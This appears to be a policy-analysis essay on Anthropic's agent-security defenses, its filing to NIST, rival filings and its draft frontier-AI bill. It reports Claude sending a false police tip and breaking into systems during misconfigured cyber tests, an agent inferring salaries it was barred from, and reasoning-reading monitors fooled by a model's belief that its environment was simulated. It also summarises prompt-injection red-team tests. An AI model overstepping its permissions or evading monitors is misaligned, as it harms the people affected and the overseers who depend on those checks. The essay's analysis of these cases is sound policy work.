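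Judging by Anthropic's own investigations, the conflict is real. Anthropic found the January cybersecurity incident in August and the police tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude had sent it, according to TechCrunch reporting that Bot Mutiny cites. If Anthropic had deleted those internal records after 30 days, it would probably have found neither. This is a good reason to keep records of high-risk work, but a much weaker reason to keep all of everyone's records.

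### Defenses against prompt injection

Anthropic doesn't expect any single defense to stop prompt injection, so it uses several in sequence. Connector permissions limit what a hijacked agent could reach. In auto mode, a scanner checks incoming material and warns Claude about suspicious content, and training should make Claude less likely to follow hidden instructions. If Claude follows them anyway, the auto mode classifier reviews the action Claude tries to take, without seeing the material Claude read.

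Layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. If one misses 10% of attacks and the next misses 10% of what remains, only 1% get through, but if the same trick gets past both, the second adds almost nothing. The cybersecurity incidents show how layers can share a weakness, although they didn't involve prompt injection. Anthropic ran new monitors on the records that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated led them to the same conclusion. Auto mode's classifiers, which don't see Claude's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and the cyber classifiers on a released model would have blocked all three.

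Two tests with outside organizations bear more directly on auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This is a strong result, but with only 72 different scenarios, the true share of similar scenarios that would work could still be as high as 4%. A real attacker can also keep changing an approach until it works. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, on the other test, and reported that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

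Simon Willison's call for independent confirmation seems fair because Anthropic was involved in both tests. Later that month, a researcher reported an attack that succeeded in most attempts.

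## How Anthropic uses these ideas in policy advice

In its August 2025 statement, Anthropic hoped that its principles could "help establish emerging standards" for agents. It had an opportunity to pursue this on January 8, 2026, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure agents. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a round-up for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Anthropic (2026) sent its reply on March 9.

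### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic's main argument is that NIST's guidance covers harm from outsiders who attack an AI system and from people who deliberately misuse it, but not harm from an agent that stays within its permissions and that nobody has hijacked.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a company bars an agent from its human resources system, but the agent works out what employees earn by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. NIST's guide to incident response defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, "without lawful authority", jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The agent arguably had authority, because the company had given it access to every document it read. Confidentiality in the technical sense was also preserved, because no document reached a reader who lacked permission to see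 it. The agent didn't affect integrity or availability, since it altered nothing and locked nobody out. By this definition, the company has had no incident, even though the agent learned what the company wanted to keep secret. The company's monitoring would probably miss the problem too, since NIST's advice on detection focuses on unauthorized access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic.

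Another example fits the argument less well. A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and everything a certain person has sent. The user means only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. Suppose 400 emails arrived in the last month, the person sent 150 over the years, and 20 belong to both groups. The user expected to lose 20 emails and loses 530. This clearly harms availability, so only the "lawful authority" part of the definition keeps the case from qualifying. Most people would also read the request as the agent did. Anthropic concedes that whether something counts as a failure often depends on context and on what the user meant, so it asks NIST for a shared vocabulary instead of a strict test.

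NIST came close to filling the gap in April 2024, when its draft guidance on generative AI listed misaligned or badly specified goals among the risks, but the final version in July left them out. The false police tip that Claude submitted in July 2026 suggests that the omission matters, because Claude used a public form and didn't break into any system. The existing definition already covers the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, because Claude had no authority to enter those systems.

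### What Anthropic asked for

Besides a vocabulary, Anthropic wants better tests. Existing benchmarks mostly test models in isolation against synthetic attacks, and each realistic assessment takes custom engineering. Anthropic asks the government to invest in reusable test environments that resemble real deployments, so that companies in regulated industries can judge how much prompt injection threatens their use of agents. In its April post, Anthropic also asked standards bodies to maintain shared benchmarks and encourage outside evaluators.

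Anthropic would like NIST to collect and share data on how people use agents, what goes wrong and which controls work. It points out that no single company's users are representative, and it wants other developers to publish studies like those it has already published. This is a good request, though the companies would still choose what to release.

Anthropic thinks developers should identify their agents on the open web so that website owners can tell them from malicious bots and decide how to treat them. It objects to companies that sit between agents and websites and block or charge agents by default. If identifying an agent mainly makes it easier to block, honest developers lose out to those who hide what their agents are. This incentive problem is real, but Anthropic sells agents that browse the web and would benefit directly from the rule it proposes.

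Anthropic sums up its advice to government as "facilitation over prescription". It argues that agents are too varied and change too quickly for technical mandates, but accepts that regulators might include expectations about measurement in their rules "where appropriate".

Anthropic tells NIST that the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure does, and that most evaluation focuses too heavily on the model. But it still recommends that NIST work mainly on evaluating models, and set standards for products only if it can keep pace with them and explain the benefit. Anthropic's reason is that product controls differ from one product to the next. That is true, but outsiders would then have the least say over the parts of an agent that Anthropic considers most important.

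### The case against mandatory approval

In its usage study of February 18, 2026, Anthropic had already written that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It advised regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, and to leave the form of that involvement open. In the March filing, Anthropic added the economic argument that a person who has to approve each step might as well do the task themselves.

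Approval fatigue supports this. Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers is better evidence than anything it had in February. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) provides some independent support. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and concludes that having a human in the loop is not enough, and that people also need to understand what the system can and can't do and to observe enough of what happens.

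But the argument is strongest against a rule covering *every* action. A government could instead require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. In the February study, Claude classified 0.8% of about a million tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, an agent would have to stop about once in 125 calls, which is unlikely to tire the people approving them. The share would be higher for some agents, such as one that mainly emails customers, and nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering. Even so, there would be far fewer interruptions than under the rule Anthropic criticizes.

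Anthropic recommends that agents flag irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database, before taking them, but it resists a legal requirement to do so. Its best reason is that a model often can't determine how much an action matters, because this depends on where the agent is running. The same problem would apply to a rule written in advance. This supports letting each organization define its own high-stakes actions, but it doesn't rule out requiring each one to have a definition.

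Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells agents that are worth more when they need fewer interruptions, and six months after the study it dropped manual approval as Claude Code's default. A law requiring approval for each action would have prevented that change. Any influence of this interest on the advice is inferred, and the quality of the evidence on fatigue doesn't depend on who produced it. The interest is still a reason to look for data from other companies before generalizing from programmers to law, medicine or finance, where Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work may take much more effort.

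### Open standards and MCP

Anthropic's support for open standards also has both a public and a private benefit. About a year after releasing MCP, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. In the April post, Anthropic argued that an open protocol lets developers build in security once instead of patching each deployment separately. Open protocols also make companies compete on the quality and safety of their agents, since no company controls the connections.

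In the March filing, Anthropic presents MCP's rapid adoption as proof that industry-led bodies can move faster than formal standards organizations. It asks NIST to recognize such bodies as credible and to join them as an observer or adviser. Its main example is the foundation that now manages MCP, which Anthropic created.

Giving MCP away reduced Anthropic's control over it, and anyone can build on it, but a company can still benefit from a standard it no longer owns. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that when one design becomes the standard, the firm behind it gains a lasting advantage because everyone else has to build to fit it. They also expect NIST's voluntary standards to become hard to avoid as courts, government buyers and insurers start to use them as a benchmark. Their main example is agent identity, so applying their argument to MCP is an inference. They don't think any one firm is currently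 dominant enough to dictate the rules.

An open protocol can still be unsafe, which is the more immediate concern for users. Anthropic admits that many integrations expose agents to unchecked material or grant far more access than a task needs. It proposes that trusted parties vet tools, as it does for its own directory, while users remain free to connect unvetted ones at their own risk.

### What others told NIST

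Many of the companies that replied shared Anthropic's preference for light regulation. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications firms, warned against "overly prescriptive or blanket" approaches (CCIA 2026). Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Anthropic's argument about incident definitions was less common, though Microsoft also made it.

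The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit supported by AI companies, listed "rogue action" first among its four main concerns. This category sounds similar to the one missing from Anthropic's list, except that the forum named prompt injection, which involves an attacker, as a core driver. Like Anthropic, the forum asked for better evaluations and guidance.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, addressed a problem closer to Anthropic's concern and proposed a more extensive remedy. Its *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) deals with agents that depart from their authorized purpose while holding valid credentials. FAI wants NIST to treat oversight of a running agent as a separate technical layer and to standardize reports of incidents and near misses, including attacks that a defense stopped. It also suggests "risk budgets", which would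 cap the total risk an agent can build up over a long task. The cap would address a series of steps that each look harmless, which approving actions one at a time can miss.

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), by Hayum, Egan and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, went further on human approval. It describes an agent that takes 50 actions and shows a person only three of them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". It favors listing criteria for when an agent needs authorization, which developers would train in as defaults because most users won't write their own. Several companies, including Docusign and ServiceNow, also proposed human checks that depend on the stakes, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. These proposals answer Anthropic's objection about fatigue while keeping a person in charge of the most important decisions. They also come closer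 to the August statement's control principle than Anthropic's filing does.

Hayum and colleagues also suggest that developers keep records of agents' behavior, though not the full content of conversations, for a minimum period such as 30 days. These records would help investigators, though Anthropic took more than 60 days to find the false police tip.

In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which showed wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organizations share information and promote standards. Anthropic had asked for much the same, but the summary doesn't commit NIST to any of it.

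### Binding rules for powerful models

Anthropic's advice is different for the most capable models. In June 2026, its chief executive, Amodei, called for much faster legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own research. In November, Amodei proposed stricter rules for the leading laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

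Between the two essays, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that, according to a spokesperson, the bill represented the proposals Anthropic had promoted since June. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

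Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's version would let the evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research.

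The draft would also override some state laws and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal system at least as strict, as reported in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite that part of the draft, calling its wording "not precise enough".

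All these proposals govern how companies develop and release powerful models. They barely cover how an agent product should ask for permission or show its work. A company could follow every rule on Amodei's November list and still sell an agent that deletes 530 emails by mistake.

Binding rules for models are compatible with voluntary guidance for agents if the choice between them depends on how much harm is possible. An imperfect rule may be justified when the alternative is a catastrophe, but a bad rule about permission prompts could slow down millions of people's work for little gain. Self-interest doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position either, since a mandatory wait between models would delay its work and cost it money.

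Anthropic's stated reasons for avoiding mandates on agents are less convincing when applied generally. It says the technology changes too fast and nobody can yet measure agent security well, but frontier models also change fast and also lack reliable measures of alignment. The distinction between model and product is unclear too, because whether a model can escape its developer's control depends partly on its harness and environment, as the misconfigured cybersecurity tests showed.

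The two positions also leave a gap. If an agent corrupted a hospital's records and 20 patients were seriously injured, health care and liability law would still apply, but the harm would be too small to justify blocking the model under the leaked bill, and any NIST guidance on the agent's design would be voluntary. A duty to report serious incidents, perhaps in the format FAI suggests, would cover such cases without dictating how anyone builds an agent. It would also produce the data that Anthropic says the field lacks, but in its filing Anthropic asked NIST only to encourage companies to share such data.
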